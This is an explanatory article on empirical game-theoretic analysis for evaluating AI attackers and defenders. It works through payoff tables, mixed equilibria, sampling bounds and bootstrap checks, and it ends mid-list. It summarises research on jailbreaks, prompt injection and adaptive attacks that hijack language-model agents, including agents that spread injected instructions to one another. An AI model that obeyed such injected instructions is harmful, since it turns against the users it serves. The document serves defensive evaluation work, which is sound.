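# Empirical game-theoretic analysis for evaluating AI attackers and defenders

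## Why attackers and defenders are evaluated as players in a game

Empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) is a method for studying conflicts that are too complicated to capture in equations but can be simulated on a computer. The analyst simulates each pairing of the sides' strategies many times, records the average outcomes in a table, and solves the table with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The survey *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2025) traces the method from work on auctions and supply chains around 2000 to its later use in poker, financial markets and computer security. In security, the sides are an attacker and a defender, and either may be a trained AI system.

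In most tests of an AI defence, a developer runs known attacks against it and reports the share that succeed. For a language model, these are mainly jailbreaks, in which the user tries to persuade the model to break its rules, and prompt injections, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. The weakness of these tests is that the attacks don't change in response to the defence. A real attacker can read the model's reply and revise the attack, and *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that an attacker can find where the defence fails this way.

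Attacks tailored to a defence can succeed far more often than the attacks it was first tested against. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, describes a similar result for agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That version resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor had. A red team then developed new attacks for it on some of the test tasks and scored them on others, and the success rate of the strongest attack rose from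 11 percent to 81 percent.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap between fixed injection templates and adaptive attacks, which observe the outcome and rewrite the injection. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the most successful template against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7 percent, compared with 41.8 percent for the most successful adaptive attack. On a Llama model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These studies used different tasks and attackers, so their figures are not directly comparable, but in all of them adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones.

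An adaptive test ends after the attacker responds to the defence. In practice, the defender then responds by retraining the model or switching filters, and the attacker responds again. Game theory is a way to reason about the whole exchange without guessing which side will move last.

### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

Suppose a company can run its email agent behind one of two defences, D1 and D2, and that two attacks exist, A1 and A2. The numbers are invented. Each cell gives the percentage of attempts in which the attack succeeds.

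| | A1 | A2 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 10 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| D2 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

D2 is the better defence against the fixed list, where attacks succeed 30 percent of the time on average, compared with 40 percent for the other defence. But an attacker who knows that the company uses D2 will send only A1 and succeed half the time. The 30 percent average is the success rate of an attacker who picks A1 or A2 with equal probability, and there is no reason to expect an attacker to do that.

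A strategy here is a complete rule of behaviour for one side. An attack agent that writes a prompt, reads the reply and tries again is one strategy, however many messages it sends. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each side, in this case an attacker and a defender. A payoff is the value of that profile to one side. The four success rates above form a payoff table.

The analyst chooses what the payoff should measure. CAISI tested five hijacking tasks on which attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. With 25 attempts at each task, the average rose to 80 percent, so a payoff table for an attacker with unlimited retries would differ from one for single attempts. The tasks also differed greatly in harm, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script, so weighting the payoffs by damage would change the table too.

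A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opposing strategy. The attacker's best response to D1 is A2, the defender's best response to A2 is D2, the attacker's best response to D2 is A1, and the defender's best response to A1 is D1 again. No pair of single strategies in this table is stable.

The solution is for each side to randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over strategies, and its support is the set of strategies it plays with positive probability. Let the defender use D1 with probability p. Then A1's success rate, in percent, is 10p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 40p, and A2's is 70p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 60p. The attacker will choose the attack with the higher rate. Raising p lowers A1's rate and raises A2's, so the defender does best where the two are equal, at p = 0.4. Either attack then succeeds 34 percent of the time, which is 16 percentage points lower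 than the rate the defender can guarantee with D2 alone.

The same reasoning works for the attacker. If the attacker plays A1 with probability q, the success rate is 70 − 60q against D1 and 10 + 40q against D2. The two rates are equal at q = 0.6, where both are again 34 percent. Together, the attacker's and defender's mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies.

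The 34 percent success rate depends on the attacker not knowing which defence is running at the moment of attack, though the attacker may know the probabilities. If the attacker can identify the defence first, say from the wording of its refusals, it can use A2 against D1 and A1 against D2 every time. The success rate is then 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 percent, which is worse for the defender than the 50 percent from running D2 permanently.

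Most pairs of strategies are not equilibria, and it helps to have a measure of how far off they are. Write U(a, d) for the attacker's payoff when attack a meets defence d, and V(a, d) for the defender's. For an attacker mixture x and a defender mixture y, U(x, y) and V(x, y) are the averages over the pairs that the mixtures produce. Regret is the most that one side could gain by changing its strategy while the other stays put:

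- attacker's regret = (max over a of U(a, y)) − U(x, y)
- defender's regret = (max over d of V(x, d)) − V(x, y)

Exploitability is the larger of the two regrets, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues call it "game regret", and some papers add the two regrets instead of taking the larger. If both sides choose by tossing a fair coin, attacks succeed 35 percent of the time. The attacker could raise that rate to 40 percent by switching to A2, and the defender could lower it to 30 percent by switching to D2. Each regret is 5, so the exploitability is 5, or 10 in a paper that uses the sum. If the defender plays D2 and the attacker plays A1, the attacker's regret is zero because A1 is already the best response. The defender could lower the success rate from 50 percent to 10 percent by switching to D1, so the exploitability is 40.

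So far the defender's payoff has been the negative of the attacker's. Such a game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and its equilibrium strategy limits how much the defender can lose. A defender who mixes 0.4 and 0.6 concedes 34 percent to any attacker who has only A1 and A2, however the attacker chooses between them. But against an attacker who only ever sends A1, the company would have done far better with D1, which concedes 10 percent.

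In a general-sum game, one side's gain need not be the other's loss. Suppose A2 takes so much computing time that using it lowers the attacker's payoff by 20 points, with no benefit to the defender. A2 is now worth 50 to the attacker against D1 and −10 against D2. At the new equilibrium, the attacker still plays A1 with probability 0.6, but the defender plays D1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, because the defender's mixture has to keep the attacker indifferent between A1 and A2. Attacks still succeed 34 percent of the time. But an attacker who has no computing penalty and uses only A2 would succeed 46 percent of the time against this defender. The accuracy of a general-sum result depends on the analyst's guess about what attackers want, which seems a strong reason to check the result against attackers with other payoffs.

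A table may also have no cycle in which each side keeps switching strategies to counter the other. One strategy dominates another if it does better against every opposing strategy, and a side with a strategy that dominates all its others has no reason to mix. Some evidence suggests that attacks on language models tend to fit this pattern. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. If that ordering held for every attack, the defender should run the most robust model. The analyst has to fill in a real table to find out whether it follows that ordering or resembles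 the example.

### How the analysis runs

Classical game theory starts from a model that specifies every action and payoff. Wellman and colleagues observe that this has worked for board and card games and for heavily simplified models of real situations, but for little else. A simulator can handle far more detail, but almost anything can happen in a simulation if the agents may behave in any way. EGTA therefore uses the simulator to produce the payoffs and game theory to identify the behaviour that would persist if both sides were trying to win.

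The work goes round in a loop.

1. The analyst chooses a few strategies for each side, which may be hand-written rules or trained agents.
2. The simulator plays attacker-defender pairs, each of them many times, because chance affects every run.
3. The analyst estimates the payoff table. In the simplest version each cell is the plain average of the runs for that pair.
4. A solver finds an equilibrium of the table.
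5. The analyst looks at the result and decides what is missing. If the numbers are too uncertain, the simulator plays more runs. If one side might have a better strategy that nobody has tried, the analyst finds or trains one and adds it to the table. Then the loop starts again from the second step.

An empirical game is a game whose payoff table comes from simulation runs. Wellman and colleagues distinguish an inner loop, which simulates and solves the game with a fixed set of strategies, from an outer loop, which adds new strategies.

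The company in the example could have started with D1 and the only attack it knew, A1. The table would then have one cell, holding 10, and the defence would look adequate. A search for a better attack on D1 finds A2, which raises the solution to 70 percent. A search for a better defence against A2 finds D2. More runs fill in the table's four cells, and the solution falls to 34 percent. The analyst then searches for an attack that beats 34 percent against the defender's mixture and a defence that concedes less than 34 percent to the attacker's mixture. If both searches fail, the loop can stop, although a failed search may only mean that the searcher was not good enough.

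The method uses adaptive testing in its outer loop, where the search for a better attack is an adaptive attack on a mixture of defences rather than a single one. A weak search will make a weak defence look safe, just as a weak red team would.

### From the real situation to the estimated table

The solver works on a table of estimated payoffs, which is three steps away from the situation that matters, where real attackers face a deployed system. The full game models that situation and contains every strategy the simulator allows. The restricted game contains only the strategies collected so far, with their exact payoffs. The empirical game, which is the one the analyst has, is a noisy estimate of the restricted game. (Wellman and colleagues call the real situation the "underlying game" and the full game the "base game".) Each step can introduce an error, and the remedy depends on the step.

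The simulator may be wrong or incomplete. CAISI ran its tests on AgentDojo, a public framework that simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a chat workspace for an agent to act in. Staff first spent several days fixing bugs in its scenarios and extending it. They added malicious tasks that it had lacked, including running code from an untrusted address and stealing a user's files in bulk, and the agent often carried them out. An equilibrium computed on the original framework would not have covered these tasks, even with more runs.

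The restricted game can also omit important strategies. Suppose the simulator allows an attack A3 that succeeds 60 percent of the time against both defences, but nobody has thought of it. In the restricted game of A1 and A2, the equilibrium has an exploitability of zero. In the full game, the attacker can raise its success rate from 34 to 60 percent by switching to A3, so the same pair of mixtures has an exploitability of 26 percentage points. This can't be detected from the two-by-two table. The only remedy is to look for new strategies, and Wellman and colleagues concede that theory offers little assurance about how close a restricted solution is to a full one until the restricted game contains every strategy.

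Sampling error is the easiest of the three to reduce. Suppose the runs of A2 against D1 happen to go well for the defender, so the measured attack success rate is 60 percent when the true rate is 70. The solver then outputs a defender mixture that uses D1 with probability 0.44, with a predicted attack success rate of 32 percent. A2 actually succeeds against that mixture 37 percent of the time. The error is modest here, and more runs will shrink it at a rate that statisticians can bound.

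### Where the method came from

Wellman and colleagues credit a 2000 paper by Armantier and others with the idea of a game limited to a chosen set of strategies. The earliest game model they can find that was estimated by simulation is in Walsh's (2001) doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan, *Market protocols for decentralized supply chain formation*. Walsh studied firms bidding in an auction that decided whether a supply chain would form and which firms would be in it. He simulated combinations of bidding strategies, estimated their payoffs and looked for approximate equilibria among them. He then joined a group at IBM that was modelling automated pricing and bidding. Their 2002 paper covered games with up to twenty agents and three strategies, and it was the first to argue openly for analysing simulated games through their equilibria.

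The name "empirical game-theoretic analysis" followed a few years later. *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, 2006) presented the approach as a way to connect game theory and simulation. The word "empirical" distinguished it from the usual practice of deducing results from a written model.

Wellman's group at Michigan developed the method over the next two decades, at first largely on the Trading Agent Competition, a series of tournaments between research teams' programs trading in simulated markets. One of the group's studies explained why the programs in the 2003 supply-chain tournament had cut prices to ruinous levels. In *Empirical Game-Theoretic Methods for Strategy Design and Analysis in Complex Games*, a Michigan dissertation, Kiekintveld (2008) reports applying the method successfully to the same supply-chain game, where game theory had previously played almost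 no part.

The tournaments also showed that a program's score depends on who else entered, which is a problem for anyone ranking attackers or defenders. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* addressed this by computing an equilibrium among the best known programs and comparing the 2006 entrants against that background. By 2014 the Michigan work had extended to computer security, with Wellman and Prakash's *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of an Adaptive Cyber-Defense Scenario (Preliminary Report)*.

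In most of this work people wrote the strategies by hand, but Phelps and colleagues evolved a trading strategy with a genetic algorithm in 2006, and in 2009 Schvartzman and Wellman trained traders by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error for a reward, though without deep neural networks. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind brought deep networks to this work in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a procedure that trains a new agent against a mixture of the opponents found so far, adds it to the table and repeats. In security work, this meant the outer loop could continue without a person having to think of the next attack. Interest in EGTA grew considerably afterwards, and researchers are still extending the procedure, as in *Global Policy-Space Response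 Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026).

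## Estimating the payoff table from simulation runs

Each simulator run records what happened, such as which messages the agent sent, which machines the attacker reached and which legitimate jobs failed. The analyst has to convert that record into one payoff for each side, then average the payoffs over the runs in each cell of the table. Different scoring rules can produce different equilibria from the same runs, and too few runs can produce an equilibrium that doesn't hold under the true payoffs.

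### What to score

The simplest score records only whether the attack succeeded. The attacker gets 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the defender gets the negative of that, so the game is zero-sum. This is enough when all successful attacks do about the same harm and all the defences cost about the same to run. It also suits an analyst who wants a worst-case figure that holds whatever the attacker's motives. Zero-sum tables are also easier to solve. Linear programming finds an equilibrium quickly, and every equilibrium has the same value, whereas the equilibria of a general-sum table can differ in how much the defender loses.

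Success must be defined before simulation runs can be scored. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) introduces the Agentic Network Security Game (ANSG), a simulated network whose machines are language-model agents. The attacker hijacks agents by prompt injection, and a hijacked agent can pass the instructions on to others. A hijacked agent may still finish its legitimate task, so a score based on completed work would not reveal the attack. The defender can audit, re-prompt, reset or isolate agents, but has only noisy signals of which ones the attacker controls. The two sides value the outcomes independently, so the game is general-sum.

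Defences also have costs of their own. Take the company with two defences and two attacks, and suppose that D1 blocks a lot of legitimate email. The company considers this as bad as 20 extra percentage points of attack success. Its losses are now:

| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 70 + 20 = 90 |
| D2 | 50 | 10 |

The attacker doesn't care about the blocked email, so its payoffs are still just the success rates. At the new equilibrium, the defender still uses D1 with probability 0.4, because that mixture keeps the attacker indifferent, and attacks still succeed 34 percent of the time. But the attacker now plays A1 with probability 0.8 instead of 0.6, and the defender's total loss is 42.

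If the blocked email counts as a 50-point loss, the company loses 60 points using D1 against A1 and 120 using it against A2, more than it would lose using D2 in either case. The company should then always use D2, the attacker will always send A1, and attacks will succeed 50 percent of the time. An analyst who had scored only attack success would have recommended using D1 40 percent of the time.

The analyst doesn't need a general-sum solver for a loss that depends only on the defence, such as lost email. Adding the loss to the attacker's payoff as a gain makes the table zero-sum without changing which attack is best against a given defence, so the equilibria stay the same. Likewise, the analyst can add an attacker's loss that depends only on the attack to the defender's payoff. This doesn't work when the loss depends on both the attack and the defence. For example, if a defence isolates a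 machine whenever an alarm goes off, the amount of lost service depends on how often the attacker sets off the alarm. The analyst then has to record both sides' payoffs separately and use a general-sum solver.

### When the defender commits first

When a company publishes its filtering rules or releases its model's weights, an attacker can study the defence before choosing an attack. A Stackelberg model fits this case better than a Nash equilibrium, in which each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. In the Stackelberg model, the defender commits to a mixed strategy. The attacker learns its probabilities, but not which defence will be running at the moment of attack, and plays a best response.

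Committing first makes no difference in a zero-sum game, nor in the blocked-email example, where the defender loses 42 either way. It can matter when something lowers the attacker's payoff without changing the defender's. In the earlier example where the attacker loses 20 points for the computing time A2 uses, the Nash equilibrium has the defender using D1 with probability 0.6, and attacks succeed 34 percent of the time. If the defender instead commits to using D1 with probability 0.59, A1 is worth 26.4 to the attacker and A2 is worth 25.4, so the attacker sends only A1 and succeeds 26.4 percent of the time. Without the commitment, a defender who saw only A1 would switch to D1 full time, and the attacker would go back to A2.

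The result again depends on the analyst's guess about the attacker's costs. If computing time is free, A2 succeeds 45.4 percent of the time against this commitment. The Stackelberg model also applies only if the defence changes slowly enough for attackers to learn the probabilities. Nash is more natural when both sides keep adjusting or the attacker can observe little. In ANSG, for instance, the attacker can't see the defender reset an agent and has to probe to find out which agents it still controls.

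### How payoff errors affect the equilibrium

Once the analyst has chosen a score, the remaining problem is random variation between simulation runs. Let U and V again be the two sides' true payoffs in the restricted game, and let Û and V̂ be their estimates from simulation. The estimated table is a uniform approximation with error e if every estimated payoff, for both sides, is within e of its true value.

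Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues proved in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) that an equilibrium of such a table has an exploitability of at most 2e in the restricted game with its true payoffs. To see why, let the attacker mixture x and the defender mixture y be an equilibrium of the estimated table, and let a be any attack in the table.

- U(a, y) ≤ Û(a, y) + e, because both payoffs are averages over the same cells with the same weights, and no cell is off by more than e.
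- Û(a, y) ≤ Û(x, y), because x is a best response to y in the estimated table.
- Û(x, y) ≤ U(x, y) + e, because these are also averages over cells that are off by at most e.

Chaining the three gives U(a, y) − U(x, y) ≤ 2e, so the attacker's regret is at most 2e. The same argument with V gives the same bound on the defender's regret. The game need not be zero-sum, but the attack a must be in the table, so the result doesn't cover attacks that nobody has collected.

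The factor of two is sometimes necessary. Suppose there is one defence and two attacks, with true success rates of 45 and 55 percent. If the runs put them at 50.1 and 49.9 percent, then e is 5.1 points and the solver picks the weaker attack. Its regret is 10 points, just inside the limit of 10.2. But the errors have to line up badly for this to happen. In the earlier example where A2's measured success rate against D1 was 60 percent instead of 70, e was 10 points, so the limit was 20, while the exploitability of the solver's answer was only about 2.5. (Lanier and colleagues prove tighter bounds by weighting each error by how much the equilibrium uses the cell.)

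Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, show that if every estimated payoff is within e of its true value, every equilibrium of the true game has an exploitability of at most 2e in the estimated table. An analyst can therefore find all the true equilibria by listing every profile whose estimated exploitability is at most 2e, and no profile on the list will have a true exploitability above 4e. Searching only for exact equilibria of the estimated table can miss some, because a small error in one payoff can remove a true equilibrium.

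### How many runs a cell needs

The analyst can't observe e directly, but can choose enough runs to make a large e unlikely. The usual tool is Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963. Suppose that each run's payoff always falls in a range of width c and that the runs are independent. The probability that the average of m runs misses the true mean by more than e is then at most 2 exp(−2me²/c²). If the table has N payoffs to estimate, the probability that at least one of them misses by more than e is at most N times as large. Setting that to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for m gives the sample size in the survey by Wellman and colleagues:

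m ≥ c² ln(2N/δ) / (2e²)

A zero-sum table of three attacks and three defences has N = 9 payoffs to estimate, and scoring each run 0 or 1 gives c = 1. For an error of 0.05 with a failure probability of 0.05, the formula gives ln(360) / 0.005, or about 1,180 runs per cell and 10,600 for the table. With probability at least 95 percent, the exploitability of the resulting equilibrium is no more than 0.1, or ten percentage points of attack success. A general-sum table of the same size has 18 payoffs to estimate and needs about 1,320 runs per cell.

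The formula gives these numbers of runs per cell for 0–1 scores and δ = 0.05:

| Error e | 3 × 3 table | 30 × 30 table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 295 | 525 |
| 0.05 | 1,178 | 2,099 |
| 0.025 | 4,709 | 8,394 |

Halving the error takes four times as many runs. The size of the table has little effect on the runs per cell, because N appears only inside the logarithm. But the larger table has a hundred times as many cells, so it needs about 1.9 million runs in total at an error of 0.05. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) notes that running the simulator is generally the computational bottleneck.

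The payoff range matters even more. Suppose the analyst scores damage instead of success, with a typical attack scored as 1 and the worst attack as 10. Then c is 10, and estimating the average damage to within 0.05 takes a hundred times as many runs as before, even if the worst attack almost never happens.

Tuyls and colleagues applied the inequality to match results between versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. In one comparison of three versions, each pair had played between 63 and 133 games. One version beat both of the others, so the equilibrium of the estimated table was for both sides to use it. With e = 0.15, they could be at least 78 percent confident that this was an equilibrium to within 2e, which is weak assurance because 2e is 30 percentage points of winning probability. By the formula above, 95 percent confidence would have required 107 games per pair, and also reducing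 e to 0.05 would have required 958.

The formula assumes that the analyst fixes the number of runs, m, in advance, and this assumption is easy to break. If the analyst checks the average after every run and stops when it looks good, the estimate will be off by more than e more often than the formula allows. Lanier and colleagues use a version that needs slightly more runs but stays valid no matter when the analyst stops.

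The runs must also be independent samples of whatever the cell is supposed to measure. In CAISI's hijacking tests, 25 attempts at each of five tasks gave 125 runs. That is enough for a fair estimate of the success rate on those five tasks, but it is very little evidence about how often attacks would succeed on a sixth. Running the same five another thousand times wouldn't help with that.

### When the payoffs vary little

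Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the payoffs, so it has to allow for the possibility that they jump between the two ends of it. Bennett's inequality, from 1962, also uses the variance. If v is the largest variance of any payoff in the table, Wellman and colleagues give the sample size as:

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) × (c/(3e) + v/e²)

The outcome of an attack that succeeds with probability r has a variance of r(1 − r). If no attack in the three-by-three table succeeds more than 2 percent of the time, Bennett's inequality requires 171 runs per cell for an error of 0.05, compared with 1,178 for Hoeffding's. An error of 0.05 is too large to be much use for success rates that low. For an error of 0.01, Bennett's inequality requires 2,700 runs per cell and Hoeffding's requires 29,431.

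The gain disappears if even one cell has a success rate near 50 percent, because v is the largest variance in the table. The company's example has such a cell, D2 against A1, and for a table like that Bennett's inequality needs slightly more runs than Hoeffding's. Bennett's inequality is most useful when every defence is strong, or when the score measures damage and very large losses are possible but rare.

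The analyst usually doesn't know the variance in advance. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues estimate it from the same runs and add a margin in case the estimate is too low. They tested this on ten classes of randomly generated two-player games, with 60 games per class and between 10 and 5,120 samples per payoff. Their bound gave a smaller error than Hoeffding's in every class. They also computed equilibria of the true games. The regret of those equilibria in the estimated games was consistently smaller than the theoretical limit.

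Those tests favoured a method that exploits low variance. The payoffs ranged from −10 to 10, and in the noisiest setting chance moved them by at most 2.5 in either direction. The resulting variance is about 2 percent of the maximum for that range. An attack score of 0 or 1 with a 50 percent success rate has the maximum variance for its range, so an analyst who scores attack success can expect a smaller gain from the method, and sometimes none.

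Lanier and colleagues calculate that, for a large general-sum security game with 30 strategies on each side, guaranteeing an exploitability of at most 0.05 takes about 512 runs per cell if the noise is about a tenth of the payoff range. Hoeffding's inequality, which can't take the noise level into account, would require nearly 9,000. Their tests on synthetic games used four runs per cell, which guarantees only that exploitability is below about half the payoff range, a bound of little use. The equilibria they found were far less exploitable than that, but they could check this only because they had built the games and knew the true payoffs.

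### Spurious equilibria

Wellman and colleagues call a profile a spurious equilibrium if it is an equilibrium of the estimated table but not of the true game. Spurious equilibria often do little harm. Suppose the only attack succeeds 20 percent of the time against one defence and 22 percent against another. If the runs happen to rank the defences in the wrong order, the equilibrium of the estimated table will use the worse one, and the attack's success rate will be two points higher. Spurious equilibria are more dangerous when there are few runs, because a profile that looks stable may then have a large regret in the true game.

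The survey illustrates this with an auction game for three bidders, each choosing from three bidding strategies, which makes 27 combinations. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random versions of the game and estimated each one from 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 samples per combination. They marked a combination as an equilibrium if its estimated regret was below a threshold set with a Bennett-type bound for that number of samples. To check which marked combinations were real equilibria, they estimated the games again with 10,000 samples. There were many spurious equilibria at 100 samples, and their number fell steadily as the samples increased.

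Part of that pattern comes from the test itself. With a small sample, the threshold is loose so that true equilibria will pass, but many other profiles pass too. A stricter threshold would let through fewer spurious equilibria but might reject some true ones. For a defender, a long list of candidate equilibria is a sign that the table needs more runs.

### Measuring the uncertainty after the runs

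The bounds so far allow for the worst combination of errors. After the simulations have run, the analyst can instead use the data to estimate how much the payoffs varied. Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman do this in *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games* with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that treats the sample as a stand-in for the population it came from. The analyst uses it to judge how far to trust an equilibrium, as follows.

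1. For each cell with m runs, draw m runs at random from that cell's own results, with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Average the drawn runs to make a new payoff table.
3. Calculate the regret of the original equilibrium in the new table, without solving the table again.
4. Repeat many times and sort the regrets. The 95th percentile is an approximate upper limit on the true regret, with 95 percent confidence.

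If one run gives payoffs for both sides, the analyst should draw whole runs rather than each side's payoffs separately, because the two payoffs may be correlated.

Bennett's inequality and the bootstrap can give very different estimates of error, as an example in the survey shows. Wellman and colleagues used an auction with two bidders and two strategies, for which they could calculate the true payoff table exactly, and estimated each cell from 20 samples. Bennett's inequality guaranteed, with 95 percent confidence, only that the payoffs were within about 5.63 of their true values. The payoffs run from about 2 to 5.5, so this bound is useless, and the resulting limit on regret is twice as large. The largest actual error in any payoff was no more than 0.25. Fifty bootstrap tables gave a median regret of 0.16 and a 95th percentile of 0.72, while the true regret of the estimated equilibrium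 was 0.01. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been lucky with this sample.

To test whether the bootstrap's 95 percent limits are right as often as they should be, Wiedenbeck and colleagues generated 1,000 random games for each of several settings, added noise, and compared the limits with the true regret. For the random games they report, with 10 or 100 samples per payoff, the true regret was below the limit 92 to 97 percent of the time. In one noisy setting with payoffs from 0 to 100, the average limit for equilibria in single strategies was 34.4 after 10 samples and 1.5 after 100. An equilibrium reported after 10 samples without a limit could therefore have been badly wrong.

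The same paper uses the bootstrap to decide when to stop sampling. The simulator keeps adding runs until the 95 percent limit on some equilibrium's regret falls below an acceptable level, which was 0.5 in the tests. In a noisy set of random games, this rule took an average of 94 samples per payoff, while a common rule of thumb, sampling until every payoff has a small standard error, took the maximum of 1,000. However, average regret was higher with the bootstrap rule, at 0.93 compared with 0.52, and the true regret was below the bootstrap's limit only 90 percent of the time. Wiedenbeck and colleagues advise collecting extra samples when the payoffs are very noisy.

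The bootstrap has no guarantee like the one Hoeffding's inequality provides. It was less reliable with only about five samples per payoff. It also fitted less well on data from a simulated credit network, where more samples didn't help much.

The bootstrap can also mislead anyone testing strong defences. If an attack fails in all 20 runs of a cell, every resample of that cell also consists of 20 failures, so the bootstrap gives a success rate of exactly zero. Yet an attack that works 13 percent of the time has about a 6 percent chance of failing 20 times in a row. For cells with few or no successes, the analyst should use a bound on the success rate that is valid even when no successes were observed.

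### Getting more information from each run

When runs are expensive, it can be cheaper to remove some of the luck from the results than to average it out. The most common technique in EGTA is the control variate. The analyst finds something that affects the payoff, varies by chance from run to run, and has a known average. If the runs happened to be luckier than average in that respect, the analyst adjusts the estimated payoff downwards:

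adjusted average = observed average − b × (observed luck − expected luck)

Here b is the change in payoff per unit of luck, which the analyst estimates by fitting a straight line to the runs.

Suppose that half of all hijacking tasks are easy, with an attack success rate of 80 percent, and half are hard, with a rate of 20 percent. The true average is 50 percent. If a cell's 100 runs include 60 easy tasks, the expected result is 56 percent. The slope b is 0.6 and the share of easy tasks is 0.1 too high, so the adjustment subtracts 6 points and brings the estimate back to 50 percent. If the correlation between luck and payoff is ρ, the adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². In this example ρ is 0.6, so the same precision requires 36 percent fewer runs.

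*Strategic Interactions in a Supply Chain Game* (Wellman, Estelle and colleagues, 2005) studied the tournament in which programs representing computer manufacturers competed to buy parts and sell finished machines. One simulation took seven hours of processor time, and the results were very noisy because consumer demand varied so much from one simulated year to the next. According to the survey, the researchers used demand as a control variate. They fitted a straight line relating each strategy's payoff to demand, and since they knew how demand was distributed, they could correct for unusually good or bad years. This cut the amount of simulation they needed by up to half. Halving the number of runs requires a correlation of about 0.7 between the control variate and the payoff, so demand must have accounted for much of the noise.

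Hoeffding's formula depends only on the range of the payoffs, so its limit on regret does not tighten when the estimates become less noisy. To get a tighter limit, the analyst has to use a method that accounts for the variance, such as Bennett's inequality or the bootstrap.

Another way to reduce the effect of luck is to give every attacker-defender pair the same scenarios, with the same tasks and the same random events wherever the simulator allows. A run of easy tasks then raises the success rate in every cell, and most of the effect cancels when the analyst compares one defence with another. Regret depends on these comparisons. If two defences have the success rates in the easy-and-hard example, using the same tasks for both reduces the variance of the difference between them by 36 percent, and the analyst does not need to know how common easy tasks are. An analyst who bootstraps these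 results should draw the same scenarios for every cell, or the resampling will put back the noise that the shared scenarios removed.

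## Choosing which attacker-defender pairs to simulate

A payoff table with five attacks and five defences has 25 cells, and one with 21 of each has 441. Adding one strategy to each side of a table with k strategies per side adds 2k + 1 cells. An analyst can reduce the amount of simulation needed by skipping cells whose payoffs would not change the equilibrium.

### The cells that confirm an equilibrium

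To confirm an equilibrium, the analyst calculates both sides' regrets. The attacker's regret uses the payoffs of every attack in the table against the defences in the defender's support, and the defender's regret uses those of every defence against the attacks in the attacker's support. Neither calculation uses the cells that pair an unplayed attack with an unplayed defence.

Suppose the company from the earlier example adds a third defence and learns of a third attack, with these success rates:

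| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| D2 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| D3 | 60 | 40 | not simulated |

At the old equilibrium, the defender plays D1 with probability 0.4, the attacker plays A1 with probability 0.6, and attacks succeed 34 percent of the time. A3 would succeed 24 percent of the time against the defender's mixture, and the attacker's mixture would succeed 52 percent of the time against D3. Neither side gains by switching, so the old mixtures are still an equilibrium, whatever A3's success rate against D3.

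Let the table have n_D defences and n_A attacks, and let the equilibrium use s_D and s_A of them. The number of cells needed to confirm it is:

n_D s_A + n_A s_D − s_D s_A

The last term subtracts the cells that the first two terms both count. In the example, this gives 6 + 6 − 4 = 8 of the nine cells. Lanier and colleagues calculate this number for two games with 21 strategies per side. In one, the equilibrium uses two strategies on each side, so the analyst needs 42 + 42 − 4 = 80 of the 441 cells, or 18 percent. In the other, it uses 12 on each side, so the analyst needs 252 + 252 − 144 = 360 cells, or 82 percent. The saving therefore depends heavily on how many strategies the equilibrium mixes.

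Simulating these cells can confirm one equilibrium, but a general-sum table may have others that involve unsimulated cells. The analyst also doesn't know the supports before solving the table. The formula therefore gives the number of cells needed to check a guess, and the analyst still needs a way to find a good one.

### What a few cells can guarantee

In the worst case, every attacker-defender pair must be simulated. *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (Fearnley, Gairing and colleagues, 2013) proves that finding an exact equilibrium of a table with k strategies per side can require all k² cells, even in a zero-sum game. The proof uses a matching game, which could represent a defender guarding one of k machines while an attacker picks one to attack. In equilibrium, both sides choose uniformly at random. If every payoff then changes slightly, both sides still use all their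 strategies, but the exact probabilities depend on every cell. With full supports, the formula above also gives k² + k² − k² = k² cells.

A rough answer is much cheaper. Wellman and colleagues describe a procedure that needs only 2n − 1 cells in a table with n strategies per side and payoffs between 0 and 1:

1. Pick any defence, d0.
2. Simulate all n attacks against d0 and find the best one, a1.
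3. Simulate the other n − 1 defences against a1 and find the best defence against it, d1.
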